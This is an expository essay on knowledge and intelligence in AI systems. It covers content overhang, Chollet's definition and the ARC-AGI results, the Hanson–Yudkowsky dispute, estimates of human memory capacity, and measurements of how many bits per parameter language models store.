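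Optimization power is the effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If recalcitrance falls to a tenth of its original level while the effort stays the same, the system improves ten times as fast.

Bostrom thought that it might be very easy to improve a system by giving it more content, because people have already written so much down. A system that reached human level without having read the internet could then quickly read all of it and become much more capable, without any improvement to its design. He called this unused supply of writing a content overhang. It is one reason he thought a machine might go from human level to far beyond it in anything from minutes to years.

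A member of the reading group asked why such a system wouldn't have read most of the internet already, while it was still "an incrementally better stupid intelligence, learning how to read". Developers use whatever helps, and a system can benefit from text before it is as intelligent as a person.

One member replied that systems below human level might not be able to read at all, so the ability would arrive suddenly, but admitted that someone would then have to explain why. Another member thought that fast reading gives only theoretical knowledge, and that real learning comes from practice and setbacks. This would make the overhang less valuable even if it existed.

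Language models fit the objection much better than Bostrom's scenario. They learn to read by predicting text, so they have already read a lot by the time they read well. GPT-3 was still well short of human level at many tasks after training on a vast amount of text. Loss also falls smoothly as developers add text, although that doesn't rule out sudden gains in particular skills.

Some of the overhang may remain, because training on a text doesn't necessarily extract everything in it. Calderon and colleagues found many facts that models had encoded but couldn't recall. A new architecture that learned more from the same text could produce a jump, though a smaller one than if the system had never read anything.

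### Chollet's definition

Hanson and Yudkowsky were both mostly concerned with what a system can do. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought that this was the wrong thing to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, his formula is:

$$\text{intelligence}\approx\text{average over tasks of}\;\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

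Priors are what the system has before it starts to learn a task, including anything its programmers built in. Experience is what it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond the situations it has practised. The full formula also gives some tasks more weight than others and requires a set level of skill. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at chess, one after studying a thousand games and the other after ten million. The first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, even though both are equally skilled.

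By Chollet's definition, a developer can give a system skill without intelligence, either by programming in a solution or by supplying so much training data that the system has little left to work out. The lookup table in *Artificial Addition* is an extreme case. The short addition procedure would also rate as having little intelligence, because the programmer supplied the whole method. Chollet differs from Yudkowsky on this point. The procedure captures addition very well, since it can regenerate every sum, but it can't learn to subtract.

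A medical program with excellent rules would be intelligent at its task under Lenat and Feigenbaum's definition, which is the power to find an adequate solution quickly. Under Chollet's definition, most of the credit would go to the doctors who supplied the rules. Both definitions are useful. A hospital that wants accurate diagnoses of common diseases has little reason to care how many cases the program needed, but that number becomes important when a new disease appears and there are only 20 cases to learn from.

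How efficiently a system learns also depends on what it already knows, as Lenat's Catch 22 implies. Someone who speaks Spanish will usually learn Italian faster than someone who speaks only Japanese, without being any more intelligent. This is why Chollet puts priors in the denominator of his measure of intelligence, and why a fair test has to control for them.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, that needs very little knowledge. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", and apply it to a new grid. The tasks use only ideas that Chollet believed people have from early childhood. They include knowing that objects hold together and that some things have goals, as well as small numbers and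 simple geometry such as symmetry. He made 1,000 tasks by hand and kept some private so that developers couldn't train on the answers.

By 2026 the best models had nearly solved this version. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% (*Claude Opus 5*).

The third version, from March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that people could solve all the games, while the best of the leading models scored only 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation gave the new model two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

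The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model, carries out its moves and manages what stays in its input. The lower score comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, so that score is the one to compare with other models' scores. The higher score comes from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. The foundation tested the same model both ways, so the 37-point gap doesn't come from extra knowledge in the weights. In Guha and Lenat's terms, the harness is part of the architecture, and changing it made a very large difference here.

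It's harder to say how intelligent these models are by Chollet's definition. ARC-AGI limits the knowledge a task requires, but not the knowledge or practice a model already has. When OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, OpenAI had trained the tested version on 75% of the public training tasks. The rules allowed this, and o3 still had to solve new tasks, but by Chollet's definition, a system that needs more practice to reach the same skill is less intelligent. Developers rarely publish enough about their training for anyone to calculate a model's intelligence this way. Still, the scores show that models have become much better at unfamiliar tasks where knowing more facts would help little.

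### A short program and a large model

If Hanson was right that people would have to write most of a system's knowledge and skills by hand, capable systems should need very long programs. The simplest version of llm.c, a program by OpenAI cofounder Andrej Karpathy, trains the company's GPT-2 model with about 1,000 lines of code, or about 40 kilobytes at 40 characters per line. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, which take up about 500 megabytes at four bytes each, so the trained model is roughly 12,000 times as large as the program. If we count only two bits of knowledge per parameter, as Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements suggest, the model could still hold 31 megabytes of knowledge, nearly 800 times the size of the program.

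GPT-3 has nearly the same design as GPT-2, but it has 96 layers, while the smallest GPT-2 has 12. A programmer can make that change by editing a number. GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Almost all the growth is therefore in the weights, which nobody wrote by hand.

This comparison leaves some things out. The code companies use for their largest models is much longer than Karpathy's, because it has to coordinate thousands of processors and prepare the training text. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that GPT-4 improved on earlier models through a great many small changes, which is how Hanson expected progress to happen. The boundary between program and weights also doesn't match the one between architecture and content, because trained weights contain methods as well as facts, and a data structure that a programmer designs for one kind of task could count as architecture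 or content.

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each of which can hold two bits, so it could contain at most about 775 megabytes. Only some of that describes the brain. If Yudkowsky's figure for chimpanzees is right, less than 40 megabytes differs between the two species. So a fairly small change in design can apparently have enormous effects, which supports his argument. However, a short description isn't necessarily easy to find, and evolution took millions of years to find this one.

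### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own knowledge of a subject into a program. This helps at first, but then progress slows, and a more general method that makes better use of growing computing power overtakes them.

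Sutton's examples include chess, where a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997 while many researchers were still trying to program human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to search for edges and standard shapes, but networks later did better by learning their own features. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in methods for discovering knowledge rather than the knowledge people have already discovered.

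This counts heavily against Cyc and against the second step of Hanson's argument. It doesn't count against the first step, because a system that learns everything for itself may still be useless until it has learned a lot. Sutton's examples are about who should supply the knowledge, and they don't show that a system can do without knowledge.

### The 2008 dispute in hindsight

One can read the history since 2008 as a victory for Yudkowsky. A short, general learning program beat a huge collection of hand-written facts, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was a new architecture. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives some evidence that the architecture mattered. Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network. Both did about equally well on tokens near the start of a passage, but the LSTMs did worse on later tokens because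 they were less able to use the earlier text.

One can also read it as support for Hanson. GPT-3 has its complete architecture before training but produces nonsense. It becomes capable only after training on a vast amount of human writing. Progress has also been more gradual than Yudkowsky expected, with several companies close together and none far ahead of the rest of the world.

Both men also got important things wrong. Besides expecting hand-written knowledge to come first, Hanson expected AI projects to share content with each other. Developers have mostly trained each new model from scratch, though often on text that other models wrote. Yudkowsky had dismissed the idea that researchers could succeed by making simple neural networks much larger. He had also listed learning from the web among the ways to avoid understanding addition, and that is close to what worked. In his essay's terms,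 developers built a machine that adds without first finding out what addition is. Computing power mattered more than he allowed, because the large networks that worked weren't practical without it.

By the bottleneck test, intelligence depends on both what a system knows and how it learns. A better architecture had nothing to learn from without the text, and most of the text was useless until an architecture could learn from ordinary writing. Hanson was closer to the truth about what a capable system needs to contain, and Yudkowsky was closer about how the system would acquire it.

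Sutton's lesson may still count against language models. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use enormous amounts of computation, as his essay recommends, but also build in a lot of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually. AlphaGo Zero did this in Go, but the rules of Go determine who won each game, and most subjects people write about have no such rules for checking an answer.

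## How much do people know, and how much of human knowledge is in text?

Language models get most of what they know from human writing, which was part of Sutton's complaint about them. How much they can learn this way depends on how much people know and how much of it they have written down. Lenat's million frames came from rough guesses about how much people know. A year earlier, a psychologist had tried to measure that amount.

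### What one person remembers

Landauer (1986) estimated in *How Much Do People Remember?* that an adult remembers about a billion bits from experience, or roughly 125 megabytes. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains that Landauer, who worked for a telephone research company, treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future. If you know what went in and measure what comes out, you can calculate how much the line carried.

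Landauer used experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many questions were true/false or multiple choice, so even a vague memory helped. Because people can often guess well, he counted as memory only the difference between their scores and those of people who had never seen the material. Dividing this by study time gave about two bits per second for every kind of material. Someone awake for 16 hours a day for 70 years would learn about 3 billion bits at this rate. Landauer also allowed for forgetting, and his estimates were around a billion bits. The rate of forgetting is hard to settle. American Educator (2015) notes that researchers studying how quickly people forget their courses had made fairly sure that nobody went back to the material, and people who do go back remember more.

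Landauer also used how well people recognise pictures to estimate how much they remember of each one. Suppose the brain gives each picture a random code, and a picture seems familiar if its code matches a stored one. There are only 1,024 ten-bit codes, so someone who had seen 1,000 pictures would wrongly recognise a new one about 62% of the time. With 14-bit codes, this falls to about 6%. The length of the codes can therefore be estimated from how often people make this mistake. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) gives Landauer's range as 10–14 bits per picture. A phone uses millions of bits for a photograph because it has to reproduce the picture, while Landauer counted only what people need to tell it from other pictures.

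His total may be too low, since people may remember details that no test covers. It also leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. Merkle thought it was probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

Mollica and Piantadosi made a similar estimate for knowledge of English by asking how much uncertainty a learner has to remove at each level of the language.

| What a speaker learns | How they counted it | Bits |
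|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 50 sounds, 15 bits each | 750 |
| Forms of words | 40,000 words, 10 bits each | 400,000 |
| Meanings of words | 40,000 words, 300 bits each | 12,000,000 |
| How common each word is | 40,000 words, 2 bits each | 80,000 |
| Syntax | Structures of 111 varied sentences | 697 |

The total is about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes, and 96% of it is meaning. The calculation represents each meaning as a small region in a space with 300 dimensions. Finding that region takes an estimated one bit or so per dimension, roughly like answering 300 yes-or-no questions. The number 300 comes from an earlier model, which Landauer helped build, that placed words according to the texts they appear in. There is no accepted theory of meaning to check that number against. Depending on the assumptions, the total could range from 0.8 million to 41 million bits.

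Even the highest figure is about 4% of Landauer's billion bits. But knowing the word "accordion" only requires knowing roughly which objects it covers, not who invented the instrument.

People can also read only a small part of what others have written. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) calculates that someone who reads two books a week for 70 years will finish 7,280 (the British prime minister William Gladstone claimed to have read 22,000). At 100,000 words per book, that is about 700 million words. The 15 trillion training tokens of LLaMA-3 8B equal roughly 15,000 such lifetimes of reading. So people either learn far more from each word than a language model does or learn much of what they know in other ways, and probably both.

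### Why counting synapses gives a much larger number

Synapses are the junctions between nerve cells, and their strengths change with experience. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (*Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, 2015) estimated how many different strengths a synapse can have. They examined synapses in the rat hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in forming memories, and found 17 pairs that connected the same two nerve fibres. Synapses in such a pair share a history of activity, so they should have the same strength. The two synapses in each pair were nearly identical in size, which is closely related to strength. Sizes across the whole sample varied by a factor of 60, which leaves room for about 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits per synapse.

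Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, rounded this to 5 bits per synapse and multiplied it by the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses. The result is $5\times10^{14}$ bits, or about 60 terabytes (they round it to 50), which is half a million times Landauer's estimate.

This is an upper limit on what the brain could record if every combination of synaptic strengths made a working brain and stood for something different. Zheng and Meister call it a vast overestimate. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* similarly distinguishes what an ideal observer could read directly from the synapses from what a network of neurons can store and safely retrieve. A brain's capacity also doesn't show how much a person has learned.

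Zheng and Meister calculated a lower maximum from how fast information enters the brain. A fast typist types about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about 10 bits per second. The record holder for memorising binary digits remembered 1,467 after studying them for five minutes, or about 5 bits per second. Someone who took in 10 bits per second for 100 years without sleeping would acquire about $3\times10^{10}$ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes, and the genome adds less than 1 gigabyte.

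This limit depends on what counts as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate of 10 bits per second includes only differences that affect the outcome of a task. It includes which key someone presses, but not how hard. The brain may also learn from things that no task measures. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment on kittens that grew up seeing only vertical stripes. If the kittens saw a 40-degree range of orientations instead of all 180 degrees, their brains could learn the change with about two bits. That may be right for stripe angles, but it doesn't show that learning thousands of faces, or learning to ski, takes as little information.

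The mathematician John von Neumann made an even higher estimate, which included every nerve impulse in a lifetime. The estimates differ so much because they measure different things:

| Estimate | Bits | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann | $10^{20}$ | All nerve impulses in a lifetime |
| Zheng and Meister, from synapses | $5\times10^{14}$ | The most that the brain's synapses could record |
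| Zheng and Meister, from intake | $3\times10^{10}$ | The most that a person could take in over 100 years |
| Landauer | $10^{9}$ | What people remember, judging by tests |
| Mollica and Piantadosi | $1.25\times10^{7}$ | What a speaker has learned about English |

Merkle concluded in 1988 that a machine with human abilities might need little more hardware than already existed, if people knew how to organise it. Ordinary computers have had room for Landauer's billion bits since the 1990s, so a lack of storage can't have held AI back since then. Landauer speculated that people retrieve facts so flexibly because the brain has far more capacity than the facts require. If so, knowledge may be harder to use in a system that has only just enough room for it.

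### Does knowing more help people think?

In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon tested a chess master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it from memory. When the positions came from real games, with about two dozen pieces on the board, the master put about 16 pieces back correctly at the first attempt, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others, so the master didn't simply have a better memory.

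Chase and Simon's explanation was that masters know many common patterns and remember a group of pieces as one unit, or chunk. A piece can be one of 12 kinds on one of 64 squares, so describing it takes up to 9.6 bits, and describing four pieces takes up to about 38. But if the four form one of 50,000 patterns that the master knows (Simon later estimated about this many), identifying the pattern takes only 16 bits. Random positions contain few such patterns.

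The sample of three players was very small, and later studies with more players found that masters keep a slight advantage on random boards. Remembering a position is also different from choosing a good move. But the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that grandmasters considered roughly as many moves as good club players and chose better ones, much as Lenat and Feigenbaum's Knowledge Principle would predict.

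Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie (1988) did a similar experiment with reading. According to Wexler's *Clearing Up Misconceptions About "the Baseball Study"*, they chose baseball because they expected many children to read poorly but know a lot about it. They divided 64 students aged about 12 to 14 into four equal groups by reading ability (good or poor) and knowledge of baseball (high or low). Each student read an account of half an inning, acted it out with figures and retold it. After a different task, the students summarised the game and sorted sentences by importance. Those who knew more about baseball did better on every measure, and knowledge helped good and poor readers by similar amounts. Poor readers who knew the game understood the passage better than good readers who didn't.

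*Some context on context* (2020) says that many people know this study only from second-hand accounts. It had just 16 students in each group, and the researchers couldn't assign knowledge of baseball at random. Children who know the game probably also find it more interesting, which may have helped them. A 1972 experiment by John Bransford and Marcia Johnson avoids this problem. They read volunteers a vague description of a household task. Those who learned beforehand that it was about washing clothes remembered about twice as much as those who learned it afterwards or not at all. Everyone knew about laundry, but only the first group could use that knowledge while listening.

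People's existing beliefs can also interfere with learning. *Learning New Information from Text* reports that average and poor readers were better at learning something completely new than at correcting a mistaken belief. When a text contradicted what they believed, they tended to answer according to their old belief.

### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

In the 1940s the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed that intelligence tests measure two kinds of ability. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, such as finding the next shape in a pattern. Crystallized intelligence is what people have learned, and tests of vocabulary and general knowledge measure it. Fluid scores tend to fall from early adulthood, while vocabulary often keeps growing into people's sixties.

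Among people of the same age, those who do well on tests of knowledge also tend to do well on tests of unfamiliar problems. Cattell thought this was because people use fluid intelligence to acquire knowledge, so faster learners end up knowing more. The correlation alone isn't enough to show he was right, because it would look the same if knowledge made people better at unfamiliar problems, or if good health and good schools improved both.

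A study by Magnus Carlsson and colleagues (2015) came closer to testing this. Swedish men used to take intelligence tests for military service at around 18, and the exact date was close to random, so some had spent more days at school than others of the same age. Ten extra days at school raised scores on vocabulary and technical knowledge by about 1% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), but had no measurable effect on scores in logic and spatial reasoning.

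A few weeks may be too short to affect fluid intelligence. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies of more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of education raised intelligence scores by one to five points. But schools teach methods as well as facts, and they give students practice at tests, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from knowledge.

The chess and reading experiments show that knowledge can help a great deal within its own subject. This supports the Knowledge Principle much better than the Breadth Hypothesis, which requires knowledge of one subject to help with a distant one. The master knew thousands of chess patterns, but they helped little even on a chessboard when the pieces were placed at random.

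### Why most written knowledge is prose

People mostly explain what they know to each other in ordinary sentences, without having to decide in advance what kinds of things they'll need to say. The designer of a database has to decide this when choosing its fields. Suppose a medical database has fields for a drug and the disease it treats. A doctor might write that the drug seemed to help in two small trials, except in patients with kidney disease, but that its manufacturer paid for both trials and the improvement may have been due to chance. The database would record only that the drug treats the disease, leaving out the exception, the context, the doubt and the reasons for it.

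A designer could add a field for each of these, but the next article would probably include something else that didn't fit. Cyc's move from frames to logic eased this problem, but people still had to translate the prose into logic. Databases are still much better for knowledge that comes in a regular form, such as star positions, prices and DNA sequences. A program can average a million prices in a table much more easily than a million prices scattered through articles.

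People often claim that about 80% of data is unstructured. The investment bank Merrill Lynch helped to spread the figure in a 1998 report, where it wrote that some estimates for an organisation's data ran that high but cited no study that had measured it. Seth Grimes, a consultant who looked for the figure's origin in 2008, found no solid measurement either. Even an accurate figure wouldn't show how much knowledge is in prose, because unstructured data includes photographs, sound and video. An hour of video can take up a gigabyte, enough space for more than 1,500 books. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of the share of human knowledge that is in prose.

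### What people don't write down

Some knowledge is hard to put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and one of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall steers toward the side they are falling to, and for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Most cyclists don't know this rule, and learning it wouldn't keep a beginner upright.

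Writing does preserve some tacit knowledge, though. Few people can state the rules of their own grammar, but their sentences follow them, so a model can learn the rules from the sentences. In the same way, it can learn a good deal about how to write a joke or a proof. Riding a bicycle is harder to learn from text because text describes cycling without containing any examples of it.

Text also leaves out what everyone knows, as Lenat complained. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme (2013) called this reporting bias. In the text they studied, the word "murdered" appeared more often than "inhaled", so a program that estimated how often events happen from word counts would rank murder as more common than breathing. People are also more likely to mention a banana's colour when it's green or blue than when it's the usual yellow. Adding more text of the same kind doesn't correct the bias, because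 the same habits shaped that text too.

People also leave important practical details out of what they write. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. He found none that had succeeded using only published descriptions. The successful ones had been in contact with people who had already built one. Some of the missing details were simple, such as the need to keep certain wires short, but nobody had realised they were important. Companies also keep methods secret, and researchers often don't publish experiments that failed.

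### How much of the rest can a model infer?

A model can infer many unstated facts, including Lenat's example that cats breathe. Vets write about cats that choke or need oxygen during an operation, and textbooks state that cats are mammals and that mammals breathe. The most obvious facts are often the easiest to infer, so reporting bias is less of a problem than it seems for a system that can generalise.

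Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi (2020) tested this on the language models of the time. The models estimated the likelihood of common but rarely mentioned events better than word counts did, but they overestimated the likelihood of very rare events, so they overcame only part of the bias. Those models were tiny by 2026 standards, and larger ones may do better.

Later models learned a surprising amount about the senses. Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to judge how similar pairs of colours, sounds and tastes were, without showing or playing them anything. The colours were given as numerical codes. The models' judgements resembled people's, and their colour ratings reproduced the colour wheel. The models may have inferred the wheel from many separate descriptions of colours, but people also write about colour wheels, so the models may have learned part of it directly.

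Text was less useful for knowledge that depends on the body. Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,400 words. The ratings agreed well on properties such as how pleasant or abstract something is, less well on how it looks or smells, and least on which body parts people use with it. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual properties. Polanyi's bicycle is therefore a better example of what text lacks than Lenat's breathing cat.

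Collins's laser is a different kind of problem. A model that knew enough physics might work out that long wires could cause trouble. But if nobody recorded which of the many possible faults stopped a particular laser from working, the model would have to ask the people who built it or help with the experiment.

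## How much knowledge can a language model store?

Landauer estimated that an adult remembers about a billion bits. If he was right, a fairly small language model with 500 million parameters could hold all of it, at the two bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. The largest models have more than a thousand times as many parameters. But developers want one model to know what doctors, lawyers, historians and programmers know between them, so that model could still run out of room. Whether it does depends on how much each parameter can hold and how much training is needed to fill it.

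### Counting what a model has learned

It's hard to measure capacity with a model trained on web text, because nobody knows how many different facts that text contains. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem by training models from scratch on only their invented biographies, which covered between 10,000 and 10 million people. They wrote 50 sentence templates for each attribute and chose templates at random each time a person appeared, so the same facts occurred in many different wordings. Each appearance of a fact counts as one exposure. In the main experiments, the models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters, and each fact had 1,000 exposures.

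They then calculated how many bits a model must contain to answer as accurately as it does. Suppose it has to say which of 300 universities someone went to. If it gives the right one a probability of 1/3, it has in effect narrowed 300 options down to three, which is worth $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits. If it's certain of the right answer, it has learned the full 8.2 bits. For the whole set of biographies, the formula is:

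$$\text{bits learned}=N\left(\log_2\frac{N_0}{e^{a}}+\log_2\frac{S_0}{e^{b}}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of people, $N_0$ is the number of possible names (160 million) and $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of attributes. The model's losses on names and attributes are $a$ and $b$, and raising $e$ to the power of a loss gives the number of equally likely options that remain for the model. Only the words that carry facts count towards the loss, so correctly predicting a phrase like "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members" does not lower it.

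The result is a lower bound on the information in the weights. The attributes are random, so they can't be compressed into fewer bits than this count, and a model with less information in its weights couldn't answer this accurately. The argument doesn't work for one fixed list of people, because a programmer could write that list into the model's code, and the model would then need no parameters.

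A model that has learned everyone perfectly stores 47.6 bits for each person's attributes, plus about five for their name. With roughly 4 million people, about one in 40 possible names belongs to somebody, so recording which names are used takes $\log_2 40$, or 5.3 bits, per person. The total is about 53 bits per person, so a model with 100 million parameters that stores two bits in each could hold the information for about 3.8 million people.

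The two-bit figure was very stable. The best models always reached it and none got above 2.3, whether they were deep and narrow or shallow and wide. It also held when Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the biographies with random strings of various lengths, attached to numbered attributes. After extra training on questions and answers, the models could also use what they had stored to answer questions about people, so they hadn't just learned to recite the biographies.

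### What lowers the capacity

Most facts on the web don't appear a thousand times in different wordings, and companies often store a model's parameters in fewer bits after training to save memory. Allen-Zhu and Li tested how much conditions like these affect the amount of knowledge a model stores. The last column below applies their results to a model with 100 million parameters.

| Conditions | Bits per parameter | People it could hold |
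|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures | 2 | 3.8 million |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 1.9 million |
| 1,000 exposures, then rounded to 4 bits per parameter | 0.7 | 1.3 million |
| 100 exposures, with seven parts junk text to one part useful | 0.05 | 86,000 |

Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding a model's parameters from 16 bits to 8 lost no knowledge, but rounding them to 4 lost about two-thirds of it. A gigabyte therefore holds more knowledge as 8-bit parameters than as 4-bit ones. It fits a billion 8-bit parameters, which store 2 billion bits of knowledge, or 2 billion 4-bit parameters, which store only 1.4 billion. They tried only one rounding method, though, and a better one might lose less.

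Junk text reduced storage by far the most. With seven junk tokens for every useful one, the model stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge from 100 exposures to each fact as it did without junk. Increasing the exposures to 1,000 raised this to about three-quarters of the junk-free amount. Starting every useful passage with the same special token, much as a Wikipedia page might begin with the site's address, cut the loss at 100 exposures from twentyfold to twofold. The model learned to favour passages with this label from the text alone, without any instruction about what the label meant.

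The design of the network made little difference after 1,000 exposures to each fact. Allen-Zhu and Li removed the feed-forward layers, where many researchers had thought transformers keep their facts, and the models still stored about two bits per parameter. After 100 exposures, removing those layers cut capacity by more than a third, and the newer design in Meta's LLaMA models stored less than GPT-2's. So an architecture can affect how quickly a model stores facts even if it doesn't change how many it can eventually hold.

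### Would Wikipedia fit?

At two bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits of knowledge, or 1.75 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. They estimate that Wikipedia contains 4.5 billion words and that the textbooks, without overlaps, contain fewer than 16 billion.

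That last step is a guess, and it holds only if each word carries less than 0.7 bits of knowledge on average. The paper's example biography contains 47.6 bits in 54 words, or about 0.9 bits per word. At that density, Wikipedia and the textbooks would contain 18 billion bits and need a model with 9 billion parameters. Real textbooks repeat each other's facts and devote many words to explanation, which would lower the estimate. But explanations also contain knowledge, and nobody has a good way of counting it in triples of name, attribute and value.

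The estimate also assumes enough training. If most of these facts appeared only 100 times during training, the model would need twice as many parameters. The facts would probably fit in a model with tens of billions of parameters, which is small compared with the leading models of 2026. Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on facts from Wikipedia and found that the models had encoded nearly all of them, which is consistent with this estimate.

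### Why other experiments give different numbers

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. They used compression to measure how much a model had memorised. If each token is one of 1,024, a sequence of 100 tokens takes 1,000 bits to write down. If a model's predictions let you write the same sequence in 300 bits, the model has memorised 700. They added up the bits memorised across each dataset, and used larger and larger datasets until the total stopped rising.

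The models stored 3.51 bits of data per parameter when each parameter took up 16 bits of memory, and 3.83 when it took up 32. Doubling the memory therefore increased the data stored by only 9%, so most of the bits in a 32-bit parameter don't store data.

Song and Ye (2026) used a similar method in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* but got only 0.785 bits per parameter. Their two-layer transformers memorised random answers to very short inputs, such as one number divided by another.

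The most likely explanation for the differences is that the tasks require the model to do different things for each bit counted. In Morris and colleagues' sequences, the model has to memorise nearly every token. In Song and Ye's task, it reads four tokens to produce one answer. It has to use some of its weights to tell thousands of similar inputs apart, but only the answers are counted. The biographies may fall in between because the model has to connect a name to a birthday however the sentence is worded. The networks and their training also differed, so these explanations are partly guesswork. The biographies are the closest match to ordinary facts, so two bits is the most reasonable of the three figures to use for them.

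A theoretical result seems to contradict all three, but it relies on parameters far more precise than real ones. In *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) proved that a transformer can memorise the answers to $N$ sufficiently distinct inputs with a number of parameters that grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{N}$. Ignoring constants, a thousand parameters might then be enough for a million answers. But a million random yes-or-no answers contain a million bits, so each parameter would need about a thousand bits of precision, and real parameters have about 16. A network of $P$ parameters with $b$ bits each has only $2^{Pb}$ possible settings, so it can never store more than $Pb$ bits. The proof also shows only that suitable parameters exist, and ordinary training might never find them.

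### What happens when a model is full

Unlike a full hard disk, which can't accept new files, a language model keeps changing the same weights during training to predict whatever text comes next. Morris and colleagues studied this by repeating their experiment with real text. To separate memorised details from general patterns, they excluded anything that a larger model, trained on much more text, could also predict.

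When there was little training text, the models memorised it. As the amount of text approached a model's capacity, the model's predictions of new text got worse. Once there was more text than it could memorise, it memorised less detail and its predictions improved again. A model with limited room does better to store a general pattern, such as a rule of grammar, than a single sentence, because the pattern helps to predict millions of sentences rather than one.

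By this measure, all the large models were trained on far more text than it takes to fill their capacity. At 3.6 bits per parameter, LLaMA-3 8B could memorise about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens of its training text, so it can't have memorised most of that text word for word. Morris and colleagues predict that for most modern models, nobody could reliably tell whether an average passage was in the training text.

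Song and Ye found that a model can generalise before it is full. They trained models on half of all the division problems in an arithmetic where numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock, then tested them on the other half. With a 113-hour clock, memorising the training answers takes about 43,000 bits, which by their measurements requires around 55,000 parameters. Somewhat larger models had room to memorise the answers, but they learned to divide correctly without memorising them first.

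Their explanation is that a model can fit its training data either by memorising it or by finding the general rule, and it does whichever is faster first. Memorising gets much slower as a model fills up. In their experiments, a model that needed a tenth of its capacity for a set of random answers memorised them in about 37 passes through the data, while one that needed half its capacity took about 3,100. A model with only a little room to spare therefore finds the general rule before it can memorise the data, while a much larger model memorises first and finds the rule later, if at all.

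This task is very small and follows a simple rule, and the crossover point only roughly predicted which models would memorise first. Limited capacity may help a model learn grammar or arithmetic, but a model won't know the name of a film's director if it has no room to store it.

### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

If obscure facts take up room in a model and can't be compressed, the number of them it knows should indicate its size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tries to estimate the sizes of closed models this way. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how many parameters their leading models have, and other estimates rely on guesses about prices and hardware.

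Li collected 1,400 questions and sorted them into seven tiers of difficulty using six models of increasing size. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model could answer it but the second couldn't. The first tier includes a question about the capital of Portugal. The fourth includes one about the year the National Pingtung University of Education opened (1940), and many questions in the top tiers are about the work of little-known computer scientists.

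Among 93 open models, whose sizes are public, the average score rose by about 16 percentage points with every tenfold increase in parameters. Size explained 91% of the variation in scores. When Li hid each model's size in turn and estimated it from the model's score and the trend among the others, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, and 72% were within a factor of two. Some estimates were much further off. The method put Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at 490 billion parameters, seven times its actual size, and Llama 4 Scout at 18 billion, a sixth of its actual 109 billion.

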